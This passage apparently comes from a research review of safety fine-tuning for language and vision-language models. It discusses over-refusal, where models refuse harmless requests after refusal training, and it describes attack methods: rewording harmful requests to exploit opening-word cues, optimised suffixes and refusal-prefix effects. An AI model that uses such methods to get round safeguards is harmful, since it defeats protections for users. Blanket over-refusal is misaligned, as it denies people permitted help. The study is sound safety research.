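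The choice of example also matters. On a damaged Llama-2 model, general examples reduced attack success from 95.2% to at most 0.3%. An example about malware left it at 16.4%, and one about personal financial advice at 15.2%. The researchers used ten examples for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not accept fewer.

Zhang and colleagues did not report testing the repaired models on safe prompts that sound dangerous. The models did as well as before on their ordinary tasks, with dialogue-summary scores changing by at most 0.3 points, so they were clearly not refusing everything. But a model can do well on ordinary tasks and still over-refuse, as the BoolQ results of Bianchi and colleagues show. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues computed a correction from a safety example and added it directly to the weights. When they made the correction too strong, the model started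 refusing harmless requests.

They explain the repair by comparing gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the weights. They found the main directions of change for one general safety example, $U_1$, and for the whole set of candidates, $U_{\text{all}}$, and measured how much the two overlap:

$$\phi = \frac{\lVert U_1^{\top} U_{\text{all}} \rVert_F^2}{\min(\operatorname{rank} U_1,\; \operatorname{rank} U_{\text{all}})}$$

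An overlap of 1 means one set of directions lies entirely within the other, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Across four models and three general examples, the overlap was between 0.75 and 0.94, so training on one example changes the weights in nearly the same way as training on all of them.

All of these examples pair a harmful prompt with a refusal, so the overlap could come from either. If it comes mostly from the refusal, training on harmless prompts with refusals should change the weights in a similar way and might repair a text model too. An easy first check would be to compute the same overlap for a few harmless prompts with refusals. This would not show whether the repaired model refuses only harmful prompts, because the gradients that make a model refuse everything might look similar.

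Guo and colleagues found that models damaged only by harmless fine-tuning are also easy to repair. Ten safety examples reduced attack success to zero after full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Performance on general tests mostly held up, although one Llama model lost more than ten points on BoolQ.

Making the reply begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also restored many refusals, without any training, in two damaged versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Attack success fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version that had earlier been trained on about 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version that had been trained on only 256. The phrase contains no information about harm, so both models must have kept something that led them to continue with a refusal, and the model with more safety training kept more of it.

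This is probably the best reason to think that benign-refusal fine-tuning could work in text-only models. The fine-tuning mostly makes a model more likely to begin with a refusal, and in these models a refusal opening was often all that was missing. But Guo and colleagues added the phrase to replies to harmful prompts, and adding it to every reply would presumably spoil many harmless ones. To be useful, the fine-tuning would have to make a model begin this way mainly when the request is harmful, without any examples showing which requests are harmful.

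### The missing experiment

A proper test would start with a text-only chat model that once refused harmful requests and no longer does. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be suitable after the full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples by Guo and colleagues, when it answered about 75% of harmful requests. Researchers would make several copies of the damaged model and train each for the same number of updates on a different mixture:

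| Training data | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | Whether further training changes refusals by itself |
| Ordinary data, and harmless medical questions with refusals | Whether the method works without pictures |
| Ordinary data, and refusals of harmless prompts of the same everyday kind | Whether a separate subject keeps refusals from spreading |
| Ordinary data, and harmful prompts with the same refusals | How much harmful prompts add |

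Mixtures that include refusals would start with a refusal share of 28.57%, and later runs would test lower and higher shares. The researchers would repeat the main comparisons with varied refusals, with and without the stop token, and with several random draws of the data.

They would test each copy on harmful requests and have a judge read the whole reply. They would also test it on XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts, everyday requests, and new medical questions. If the second copy refused nearly all the medical questions but still answered the harmful requests, it would have learned only to refuse medical questions. If it refused everything, the difference $S$ between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts would be close to zero.

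Another useful test would be to give the same training to a pretrained model that has never had safety training. If benign refusals only restore what earlier safety training taught, the damaged chat model should return to refusing mainly harmful requests, but the pretrained model should not learn to do so. If both models end up refusing mainly harmful requests, the ability to tell which requests to refuse probably comes from pretraining, as the results of An and colleagues suggest, and the method could add refusals as well as restore them.

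## How many harmless requests does the model start to refuse?

Benign-refusal fine-tuning trains a model to refuse 2,000 harmless questions, so the model will almost certainly refuse some other harmless requests too. The text-only model in the previous section that was trained to give the same refusal sentence every time ended up refusing everything. The multimodal models of Wang, Guan and colleagues refused far fewer harmless requests, though how many depends on which requests are tested.

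### Safe prompts and questions about pictures

Wang, Guan and colleagues tested the models on XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which are text-only, and on 1,000 examples from each of three collections of conversations about images. They tested only the two LLaVA-1.5 models on the image collections. The table gives the percentage of harmless requests each model answered, as measured by string matching.

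| Harmless requests | 7B, released | 7B, VLGuard | 7B, benign refusals | 13B, released | 13B, VLGuard | 13B, benign refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe prompts | 92.0 | 77.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 77.6 | 90.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 instruction data | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 99.6 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 98.3 |
| MMInstruct | 100 | 99.0 | 88.4 | 100 | 99.2 | 85.9 |

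Training on benign prompts with refusal answers barely changed how many of XSTest's safe prompts these two models refused. The 7B model refused four more than before and the 13B model one fewer, while VLGuard training added 37 refusals for the 7B model and 31 for the 13B. The effect was slightly larger on the other two models. Yi-VL-6B went from answering 95.2% of the safe prompts to 89.2%, and the Mistral version of LLaVA-NeXT went from 94.8% to 91.2%. Both still answered more than they did after VLGuard training (84.4% and 87.6%).

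When refusals of safe prompts are also counted, VLGuard's advantage on text prompts depends on the model. Let $S$ be the refusal rate on unsafe prompts minus the rate on safe ones. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, $S$ was 0.72 after fine-tuning on benign refusals and 0.74 after VLGuard. For the 13B model it was 0.81 and 0.75, so VLGuard's extra refusals of unsafe prompts came with at least as many extra refusals of safe ones. On Yi-VL-6B and LLaVA-NeXT, $S$ was about 0.2 higher after VLGuard.

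The ranking reverses on MMInstruct. The two LLaVA-1.5 models refused 116 and 141 of 1,000 questions after training on benign refusals, compared with 10 and 8 after training on VLGuard. They had answered all of these questions before training.

Wang, Guan and colleagues attribute this to the medical data. Many LLaVA-Med questions ask for a description of the picture, and a model that learns to refuse them tends to refuse similar requests about other pictures. They call this the main limitation of their study.

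Description requests are probably not the whole explanation, because LLaVA-Instruct also contains plenty of them and the models still answered more than 98% of its questions. But LLaVA-Instruct is part of the LLaVA-1.5 collection, which also supplied the 5,000 ordinary training examples, so the models had just been trained to answer similar questions about similar pictures. MMInstruct comes from a different source, and its description requests may resemble the refused training examples more than the answered ones. If so, the near-perfect results on the two LLaVA collections are weak evidence of how the models would respond to new users, and the MMInstruct result is more concerning. Sorting the refused MMInstruct questions by type would help test this, but the researchers published no such breakdown. They also didn't run the test on Yi-VL-6B, the model that lost the most accuracy on VizWiz.

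### What a fixed refusal sentence teaches

VLGuard and benign refusals seem to cause over-refusal in different places, and an experiment on the wording of refusals helps to explain why. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned pretrained text-only models on 1,024 ordinary Alpaca examples and 256 harmful prompts from the dataset of Bianchi and colleagues. Most of that dataset's answers to harmful prompts open with a stock refusal and then give a reason. Kim and Kim had a larger model rewrite these answers to contain only the refusal sentence, only the reason, or both.

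A model trained only on reasons does not apologise or say that it can't help. When asked how to blow up a house, it replied that doing so is illegal and dangerous, which the judge counted as not complying. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it gave instructions. The model trained on both parts refused both requests.

The next table shows the percentage of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered after each kind of training. MaliciousInstruct is another set of harmful instructions. OKTest, like the safe half of XSTest, contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

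| Answers to the harmful training prompts | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (safe) | OKTest (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence only | 3 | 2 | 48 | 44 |
| Refusal sentence, then reason | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Reason only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
| Reason that names the requested act | 4 | 5 | 80 | 72 |
| Varied refusal sentences, then reason | 2 | 2 | 55 | 55 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 2 | 4 | 44 | 46 |

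Dropping the refusal sentence let the model answer far more harmless prompts, but also a few more harmful ones. It did not make the model easier to attack with cleverly worded prompts. On four test sets that include such prompts, the model trained on the reason alone complied with 25% (HarmBench), 8% (JailbreakBench), 17% (WildJailbreak) and 29% (SORRY-Bench). The model trained on both parts complied with 25%, 11%, 19% and 27%. The model trained on the refusal sentence alone complied most often on all four, with 31%, 13%, 24% and 30%.

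The length of the answers does not explain the difference. Kim and Kim cut each reason to its first sentence, making the answers about as long as the refusal sentences, and models trained on these shorter reasons still answered many more harmless prompts than models trained on refusal sentences. More surprisingly, the thank-you version caused nearly as much over-refusal as the apology, even though it contains no refusal. A fixed opening of any kind seems to be part of the problem, presumably because a model can learn to produce it in response to a few striking words, such as "shoot", and ignore the rest of the prompt, which is harder to do when the answer gives a specific reason.

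Kim and Kim tested this by adding the refusal sentence only to the training answers whose prompts contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. Adding it for "shoot" lowered the share of harmless "shoot" questions answered from 88% to 72%, but barely changed the share for "kill" and "drug" questions. The share of "money" questions answered fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42% when any of the other four words was. With only 50 test questions per word, the smaller effects could be due to chance.

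Benign-refusal fine-tuning uses the same sentence-only answer every time, so a model can again fit the data by relying on a crude cue. Harmful prompts contain words such as "kill", and a model that relies on them will refuse to explain how to kill a computer process. Questions about chest scans rarely contain such words, so the cue is more likely to be a medical picture or a request to describe one. That would produce little over-refusal on XSTest and more on image descriptions, as Wang, Guan and colleagues found. This explanation is an inference, since Kim and Kim trained only on harmful prompts and only in text.

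Their remedy does not work for harmless prompts, because there is no truthful reason to refuse, for example, to say where a lesion is on a published scan. Invented reasons have their own problems. When Wang, Guan and colleagues trained a model on VLGuard with arbitrary reasons for refusing, it refused a request about buying illegal drugs, giving the reason that its programming did not let it provide opinions or beliefs.

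Some harmless questions about a picture can be refused honestly because the picture doesn't show the answer. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) studied such questions. One model, InternVL3-8B, refused 26.6% of them without any special instruction. Further training made models refuse more often, but some of the resulting replies combined refusal language with an attempted answer. These questions might make better refusal examples than medical ones, since each refusal could give a true and specific reason. It is not known whether refusals learned from them would spread to harmful requests.

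### Harmless phrases that become linked to refusal

Harmful requests consist largely of harmless words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help creating a fake testimonial video. Training a model to refuse this request also links refusal to "Can you help me" and "create a video". The paper uses the term "refusal triggers" for the harmless cues that remain when the harmful intent is removed.

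To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts to remove the harm and keep everything else, and checked that GPT-4o would answer the rewritten prompts. They then tested these prompts on an "uncensored" Llama-3 model, a version that rarely refuses. It refused 3.6% of them before safety training and 71.4% after training on harmful prompts with refusals, mixed with ordinary data. When GPT-4o reworded the prompts to be much less like the originals, the trained model refused 45.4%, so it refused harmless prompts more often when they resembled the harmful ones.

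The remedy is to pair these cleaned-up prompts with normal answers and use them as the harmless part of the training data. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca. The table gives string-matching results for the same Llama-3 model.

| Test | Before safety training (%) | Alpaca as harmless data (%) | Matched harmless data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
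| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Harmless but sensitive requests refused (OR-Bench, hard set) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

For this model, refusals were above the starting level on every harmless test, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brought them below it. The comparison with Alpaca also looks too favourable to their method. It is odd for a model to refuse 96% of school maths problems after seeing 22,000 normal answers, and Kim and Kim's Llama model, trained on far fewer Alpaca examples, still solved more than half of the GSM8K problems. Xue and colleagues' comparison of different sets of harmless examples is more convincing. As they made the examples progressively less like the harmful prompts, refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% to 54.6% and then 60.3%, while attack success on SORRY-Bench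 fell by about four points.

Correct answers in the training data may not be enough to prevent this. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain why with gradients. For a harmless request $x$ with normal answer $y$ and refusal $y'$, they measure how strongly the model prefers to refuse:

$$m = \log p_\theta(y' \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

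Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient of the loss on harmful prompts with refusals, and let $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{answer}}$ be the gradients for teaching the model to refuse or answer $x$. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the harmful examples changes the preference by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{answer}},\; \bar g \rangle$$

The angle brackets denote a dot product, which is larger the more two gradients point the same way. The model therefore moves toward refusing $x$ whenever training on the harmful examples changes its weights more like training it to refuse $x$ than like training it to answer $x$. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat for harmless requests that sound risky.

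The formula holds for any training examples, so $\bar g$ could also be computed from medical questions paired with refusals. These examples all have the same target sentence, so their gradients may well resemble the gradient for refusing almost any request with that sentence. Measuring this similarity on a few hundred everyday requests would take little compute and could show in advance which ones a model is likely to start refusing.

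Matched examples are harder to use with benign refusals than with harmful ones. A harmful prompt and its cleaned-up version differ in intent, and a model can learn to respond to that difference. If some medical questions have refusals as targets and others have normal answers, the model has no such difference to learn from, much as when Wang, Guan and colleagues attached refusals to LLaVA-1.5's own prompts. A partial match looks more promising. Developers could keep the medical refusals and add requests to describe everyday pictures, from several sources, with normal answers. This might reverse most of the loss on MMInstruct, but it might also weaken the protection.

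### Borderline examples in a newer model

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* shows how much such examples can matter in a current multimodal model. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on only 120 refusals of harmful requests, along with 1,400 borderline harmless requests and 1,548 routine exercises in locating objects, so refusals made up about 4% of the data. They created many of the borderline requests by adding a fact to a harmful one. For example, asking which of two strangers is the researcher invites a stereotyped answer, but the question is fair if the prompt says that the person on the left has a doctorate and runs a research project. The model supplied the answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones.

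The 300 harmless but sensitive-looking requests in MOSSBench were one measure of the side effects. The table shows the effect of leaving out parts of the training data. The second column covers harmful requests to locate something in a picture. The fourth covers harmless requests to pick out a person, where the prompt gives the facts needed to do so.

| Training data | Harmful requests refused (%) | MOSSBench requests refused (%) | Harmless requests to pick out a person refused (%) | Accuracy at locating objects (%) |
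|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 9.7 | 15.3 | 0.3 | 65.5 |
| Full mixture | 96.5 | 24.7 | 1.3 | 65.4 |
| Without borderline requests | 99.8 | 91.3 | 100 | 65.1 |
| Without any safety examples that call for a text answer | 94.2 | 55.0 | 2.3 | 68.2 |

With the full mixture, the model refused 28 more of the 300 harmless MOSSBench requests than before. It also refused more of the harmful requests that MOSSBench pairs with them, 85.2% instead of 73.8%. Among the harmless requests, refusals did not increase when the picture merely contains something that looks risky, but they nearly tripled, from 9% to 26%, when the request has a harmful but far-fetched reading. A second model, VisionReasoner-7B, went from refusing 2.3% of the harmless requests to 13.0%. These increases are much smaller than the rise to 95.0% that VLGuard training caused in the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B.

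Without the borderline requests, the model refused nearly everything in MOSSBench, even though its training data contained many ordinary examples and only 7% refusals. However, the remaining ordinary examples all asked the model to locate objects, not to answer in words. The last row suggests that the kind of request matters. When the borderline requests were also all locating requests, the model still handled harmless locating requests well but refused more than half of MOSSBench, whose questions need a text answer. Normal answers seem to prevent refusals mainly for the kinds of request they come with, which fits the contrast between LLaVA-Instruct and MMInstruct.

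The model that refused every harmless request to pick out a person still located objects as well as the released model, so an ordinary ability test would not have revealed this damage.

### What to measure before accepting a low attack success rate

Harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones, so a small rise in over-refusal can affect many more people than the attacks do. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful. Based on the MM-SafetyBench results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, benign-refusal fine-tuning would stop about 91 attacks that had worked before. The model would also start refusing about 1,150 of the 9,900 harmless requests if they were like those in MMInstruct, or about ten if they were like those in the LLaVA-1.5 data. A developer should therefore take a sample of the requests the model will actually receive and compare its replies before and after the fine-tuning.

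That sample will contain few of the hardest cases, so it needs additions. Some should resemble the refused training examples, here questions about medical images and requests to describe other pictures. Others should be harmless requests that sound or look dangerous, with and without pictures. If the defence is against typographic attacks, the sample also needs plainly harmless text in the same layout as the attacks.

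XSTest is too easy to be the only test of whether a model refuses harmless requests. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the same models refused, on average, 12.1% of XSTest's safe prompts and 40.5% of the prompts in their own benchmark. The second figure is higher partly because they kept only prompts that at least one model had refused, but people then checked that the prompts in the test set could be answered safely. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully answered fewer than half of these. XSTest is also small. With 250 prompts and a rate near 90%, the margin of error is almost four percentage points either way, so it can't reliably detect a change of the size seen in the LLaVA-1.5 models.

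The scoring method can matter as much as the choice of prompts. When Kim and Kim scored one model's replies to the safe XSTest prompts, a lenient judge counted 81% as answers, a stricter judge 71%, and human readers 74%. Some of the disputed replies seemed helpful but avoided the question or gave mostly warnings. String matching would miss many of these. On harmful prompts, it understates the safety of a model trained on reasons alone, because that model's refusals contain no stock phrase.

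Zhang, Xu and colleagues sort replies into refusals, full answers, and partial answers that help but leave out anything dangerous. On their benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 answered 87.5% of the harmless prompts in full, and 99.7% in full or in part. Evaluations of benign-refusal fine-tuning should count partial answers separately on both harmful and harmless prompts, because the training doesn't stop the model from continuing after the refusal sentence.

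## Which harmful prompts still get an answer?

If a model refuses because of a superficial feature of a prompt, it will refuse harmless prompts that have the feature and answer harmful ones that lack it. Models trained on VLGuard make both mistakes. They refused nearly every harmful request in the usual tests, but changing the opening of a request was often enough to get an answer. Other harmful prompts get an answer because the danger is apparent only when the picture and the text are considered together. Nobody seems to have tested benign-refusal fine-tuning against either kind of prompt, so one can only infer its weaknesses from experiments with other training data.

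### Opening words that predict a refusal

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, counted the first words of the questions in VLGuard. "What" opens more than 80% of the questions that have a normal answer. "Can" and "share" mostly open questions that have a refusal, and "share" never opens one that has a normal answer. None of these words is related to danger. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and it apparently phrased the harmful and harmless ones differently.

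For an opening word $w$, the fraction of training questions that have a refusal as their target is

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid w) = \frac{n_{\text{refused}}(w)}{n_{\text{refused}}(w) + n_{\text{answered}}(w)}$$

VLGuard has about 1,000 answered questions and 2,000 refused ones. At least 800 of the answered questions begin with "what". If, for illustration, 100 of the refused ones do too, then at most one in nine questions beginning with "what" has a refusal as its target, compared with two in three overall. Every question beginning with "share" has a refusal as its target. The first word of the question therefore predicts the first word of the answer fairly well, and most of the training signal comes from the first few words of the answer. The loss does not favour using the meaning of a question over using an easier clue such as its first word.

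To see whether models had learned this clue, the researchers reworded harmful requests to open like the answered questions, and harmless requests to open like the refused ones. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. When a request was reworded three ways, it counts as answered if any of the three replies was unsafe.

| Training | Harmful requests answered, original wording (%) | One rewording (%) | Three rewordings (%) | Harmless requests refused, original wording (%) | One rewording (%) |
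|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 64.25 | 74.43 | 90.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| VLGuard mixed into instruction tuning | 0.23 | 24.66 | 54.98 | 4.48 | 91.76 |
| VLGuard after release | 0.23 | 25.34 | 46.83 | 2.69 | 90.83 |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 442 harmful and 558 harmless requests. If so, the model in the middle row answered one harmful request in its original wording and 243 after three rewordings. It refused 25 harmless requests before and 512 after.

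Part of the jump from 0.23% to 54.98% comes from the extra tries. With one rewording the figure was 24.66%, although the paper's text puts it at 29%. If three tries were independent and each succeeded 24.66% of the time, at least one would succeed in

$$1 - (1 - 0.2466)^3 \approx 57\%$$

of cases, which is close to the observed figure. Success therefore seems to depend more on the particular rewording than on the request. Few requests are likely to be safe from someone who keeps trying, and the success rate did approach 90% as the number of tries increased.

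Several checks suggest that the opening word is responsible. Paraphrases without it remained ineffective. When the researchers hid the word "what" from the model, the probability of a refusal rose sharply, and hiding "share" lowered it. Blurring the pictures, adding noise or altering their colours changed the results by only about a point, so the model is relying on the text.

The effect of a word also depends on the training data. In SPA-VL, a dataset that ranks better and worse answers, most questions open with "what", and the preferred answers to harmful questions are refusals. For a model trained on SPA-VL, opening a harmless request with "what" raised refusals from about 39% to 79%, the opposite of its effect after training on VLGuard. The opening word that weakened this model's refusals is rare in SPA-VL.

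The weakness also appears on the benchmarks where VLGuard had looked almost perfect. For the model with VLGuard mixed into its instruction tuning, three rewordings raised attack success from 0.6% to 48.8% on MM-SafetyBench and from zero to 20% on FigStep. The 13B model did no better than the 7B model on VLGuard's own test requests, and attack success against it rose from 0.45% to 57.01%.

"Mirage" is still too strong a word for what VLGuard training achieves. After one rewording, the trained models answered about a quarter of the harmful requests, while the released model answered three quarters. The scoring may also overstate the danger. Chen, Yao and colleagues set aside the refusals, then used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge whether each remaining reply was a clear, detailed answer to the question. They counted every such reply as unsafe, but the judge was not told to check whether the content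 was harmful, so a harmless answer to a reworded question would count too.

The researchers also tried an optimised suffix, a string of odd-looking text that a program finds by searching for text that makes a model comply. With three tries, it succeeded 5.54% of the time against the model with VLGuard mixed into its instruction tuning, about a tenth as often as the rewordings. The researchers had optimised the suffix against the released model, using a single request, and then applied it to the fine-tuned models. A suffix optimised against a fine-tuned model would probably have worked better, so the low success rate does not show that such suffixes are weak in general.

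Rewording might also reveal differences that earlier tests of VLGuard missed. Wang, Guan and colleagues found that dropping VLGuard's acceptable questions barely changed attack success, but nearly every version of the data had reduced it to almost zero. Dropping those questions also removes at least 800 answered examples that open with "what". If the word counts cause the weakness, a model trained on that version should resist rewording better, unless the ordinary data contain enough similar questions to teach the same clue.

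### Could benign refusals leave a clue of their own?

The models in these experiments learned from harmful prompts, whereas benign-refusal fine-tuning uses harmless ones. Whether the benign-refusal data contain a similar clue depends on where the refusals come from.

Assigning refusals at random within a single collection of prompts cannot create a cue that predicts refusal. When Wang, Guan and colleagues attached 2,000 refusals to LLaVA-1.5's own prompts, about 28.57% of questions should have had a refusal as their target, whatever their opening word, subject or picture, apart from chance variation. A model could still memorise individual examples, but that would not help it with new prompts.

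In the main version of the method, all 2,000 refusals go with medical images, and almost all the answered examples have everyday pictures. In this data, the probability of a refusal is close to 100% for a medical image and close to zero for anything else. Medical vocabulary predicts refusals in the same way. The opening words might too, because the medical and ordinary questions come from different sources. Leaving out vague medical questions that began with "What about" also removed some "what" questions from only the refused examples. Nobody seems to have published the word counts.

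This is an inference from the make-up of the data, and no experiment has tested it. It also can't be the full explanation, because the fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B refused about 94% of the requests in MM-SafetyBench, most of which are unrelated to medicine. But the subject could still matter when other signs of harm are weak, so a harmful request might be more likely to get an answer if its picture and question look like the ordinary training data.

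The easiest check would be to count the opening words in the 7,000 training examples and calculate the refusal rate for each. Researchers could also test whether the 94 or so MM-SafetyBench requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered resemble the ordinary data more than the refused requests do.

A stronger test would vary subject and harm separately by pairing both harmful and harmless requests with medical and everyday pictures, and would word every request in several ways. If refusals depend on the subject, they should be more common with medical pictures even when the harm is the same. Refusals should change with the wording if they depend on the opening words. These tests should report results for both single and repeated tries, and include paraphrases that keep the original opening.

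An even more informative test would train one copy of the model to refuse medical questions and answer everyday ones, and another copy to do the reverse. If both copies refused the same harmful requests, the subject of the refusal examples would hardly matter. If each copy mainly refused harmful requests that resembled its own refusal examples, much of the protection would come from the choice of subject.

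Checks on opening words and image subjects would still miss some possible clues. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) attributes text-only models' over-refusal of prompts with verbs such as "kill" to particular attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words. These heads respond to the verb but give little weight to the noun that would make its meaning clear. A model trained on medical refusals is more likely to link refusal to requests for a description, as the MMInstruct results suggested.

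### Removing harmful answers instead of teaching refusals

Chen, Yao and colleagues propose to avoid refusal targets altogether. Their alternative is machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model while leaving its other abilities intact. The training minimises a sum of two losses:

$$L(\theta) = \ell_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta) + \gamma\,\ell_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

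The second term includes the usual loss on harmless examples, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. One of the two versions they tested, RMU, uses this unlearning loss:

$$\ell_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is a harmful question together with a harmful answer, $M_\theta(x)$ is the model's activation at a chosen layer, $u$ is a random vector and $c$ sets its length. Training pushes the activations for harmful material toward this random vector, which carries no meaning, while part of the retain loss keeps the activations for harmless material where they were. The other version, NPO, makes the model assign a lower probability to harmful examples than the starting model did, with a penalty that fades as that probability falls.

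Neither version has a refusal as a target, so neither trains the model to associate "share" with refusing. The next table shows what kind of reply LLaVA-1.5-7B gave to harmful requests in their original wording, and how each version performed on reworded requests.

| Training | Harmful answer (%) | Irrelevant reply (%) | Refusal (%) | Harmful requests answered, three rewordings (%) | Harmless requests refused, one rewording (%) |
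|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 64.25 | 30.09 | 5.66 | 90.27 | 0.36 |
| VLGuard mixed into instruction tuning | 0.23 | 0 | 99.77 | 54.98 | 91.76 |
| NPO | 2.49 | 46.42 | 51.09 | 12.92 | 11.69 |
| RMU | 1.29 | 93.96 | 4.75 | 10.18 | 7.56 |

Unlearning greatly reduced both problems, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures. RMU lowered the model's score on VQAv2, a large general test, from 78.53% to 77.04%, and its ScienceQA score by just under two points.

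The larger problem is that after RMU the model hardly ever refused harmful requests, and 94% of its replies to them were irrelevant. The judge's instructions for that category cover vague, badly written and nonsensical replies. Nonsense stops an attacker about as well as a refusal does, but a user with a legitimate reason for asking cannot tell that the model has declined, and a user in danger gets no warning. A developer who monitors refusals to detect misuse would also lose most of that signal.

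Unlearning needs harmful questions, and RMU also needs harmful answers, both of which benign-refusal fine-tuning avoids. With a tenth of the harmful examples, RMU let 22.12% of harmful requests through after three rewordings, still less than half the rate for VLGuard. However, the rewordings exploit a clue that only refusal training creates, so it's unsurprising that unlearning resists them. The optimised suffix also did little against unlearning, but the researchers had not designed any of their attacks to defeat it. They do not report trying the simpler remedy of rewriting VLGuard's questions so that each opening word appears equally often with refusals and with answers.

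### A harmless picture with a harmless question

Some dangerous prompts contain no harmful words or images for a model to react to. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark, SIUO, of 167 such prompts. People wrote them, and they cover nine areas, including self-harm, privacy and dangerous behaviour. In one, a user who feels cold asks for the warmest place to put their hands, and the picture shows an open fire.

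*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* identifies three abilities that a model needs. Every case requires integration, which the 2024 version defines as understanding the picture and the text together. Some cases also require knowledge. For example, a model has to recognise the Terracotta Army to see how serious a question about cutting a piece off one of its statues is. Others require reasoning about what the user intends, because the text does not state it.

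Human readers judged 21.56% of replies from the released LLaVA-1.5-7B safe. GPT-4V did best of the fifteen models, at 53.29%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current models. The LLaVA-1.5-7B figure is still relevant here because Wang, Guan and colleagues did most of their work on that model.

A model can give a safe reply without understanding the prompt. *MSTS* (2025), a set of 400 test prompts that combine a picture with text, has a separate category for replies that are safe by accident. This category included 9.0% of MiniCPM-2.6's replies, compared with 2.3% when the researchers wrote the same requests entirely in text.

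SIUO also rates whether a reply is useful. Wang, Ye and colleagues argue that someone who may be thinking of suicide needs concern and advice, so a bare refusal is not an effective answer. A stock refusal with a poor explanation, like those the fine-tuned Yi-VL-6B gives, might therefore count as safe on SIUO without giving the user the help they need.

### When the text gives the danger away

Older benchmarks can make a model look better at combining pictures and text than it is. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSBench*, describe a problem they call visual leakage, in which the text repeats whatever is dangerous in the picture. If $J$ is a safety judge, $T$ the text and $I$ the image, an unsafe prompt has leakage when

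$$J(T, I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe}$$

The judge does not need the picture to identify unsafe prompts. In four datasets, the share of prompts that an image-reading version of Llama Guard called unsafe with the picture was less than one percentage point higher than the share it also called unsafe from the text alone. One of the four was SafeBench, the set of questions behind FigStep. The criticism applies less to the FigStep prompts that Wang, Guan and colleagues used, because their text is neutral, but the dangerous words are still legible in the picture.

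When a prompt's text reveals the danger in its image, which is called leakage, training on text alone can raise safety scores almost as much as training on images and text. Hu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on text alone, and its safety rate on SafeBench rose from 50.61% to 96.40%, compared with 99.20% after training on VLGuard. They then built VLSBench, a set of 2,241 image-text pairs in which the text does not reveal the danger. GPT-4o judged the replies and counted both refusals and warnings as safe.

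| Model | Released (% safe) | Text-only safety training (% safe) | VLGuard (% safe) | Refusals after VLGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.60 | 13.99 | 21.26 | 2.32 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 8.65 | 14.71 | 28.03 | 6.60 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.77 | 67.42 | 78.39 | 15.55 |

After VLGuard training, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused almost all typographic attacks but only 2.32% of the prompts here. Most of its safe replies were warnings. Fine-tuning on harmless prompts with refusal answers teaches a model less about harm, so it is unlikely to do better.

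The result for Qwen2-VL-7B shows that the same dataset can help one model far more than another. This model may have gained more because it was better at combining pictures and text, and the training drew on that ability. But its score on MM-Vet, the test of general ability with images, fell from 53.76 to 30.27 after VLGuard training, so some of the gain may come from refusing prompts whether or not they are harmful. VLSBench can't be used to check this because all its pairs are unsafe.

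### Training that requires the combination

*Compositional Unalignment* reports a more direct way to train models for such cases. The researchers used 710 everyday photographs. For each one, another model wrote a question that is innocent on its own but dangerous with that photograph, and a second question that is harmless. The training answer to the dangerous question declines and suggests something safer, while the harmless question gets a normal answer. This produced 1,420 examples. The researchers had to go through about 122,000 photographs to find 710 suitable ones.

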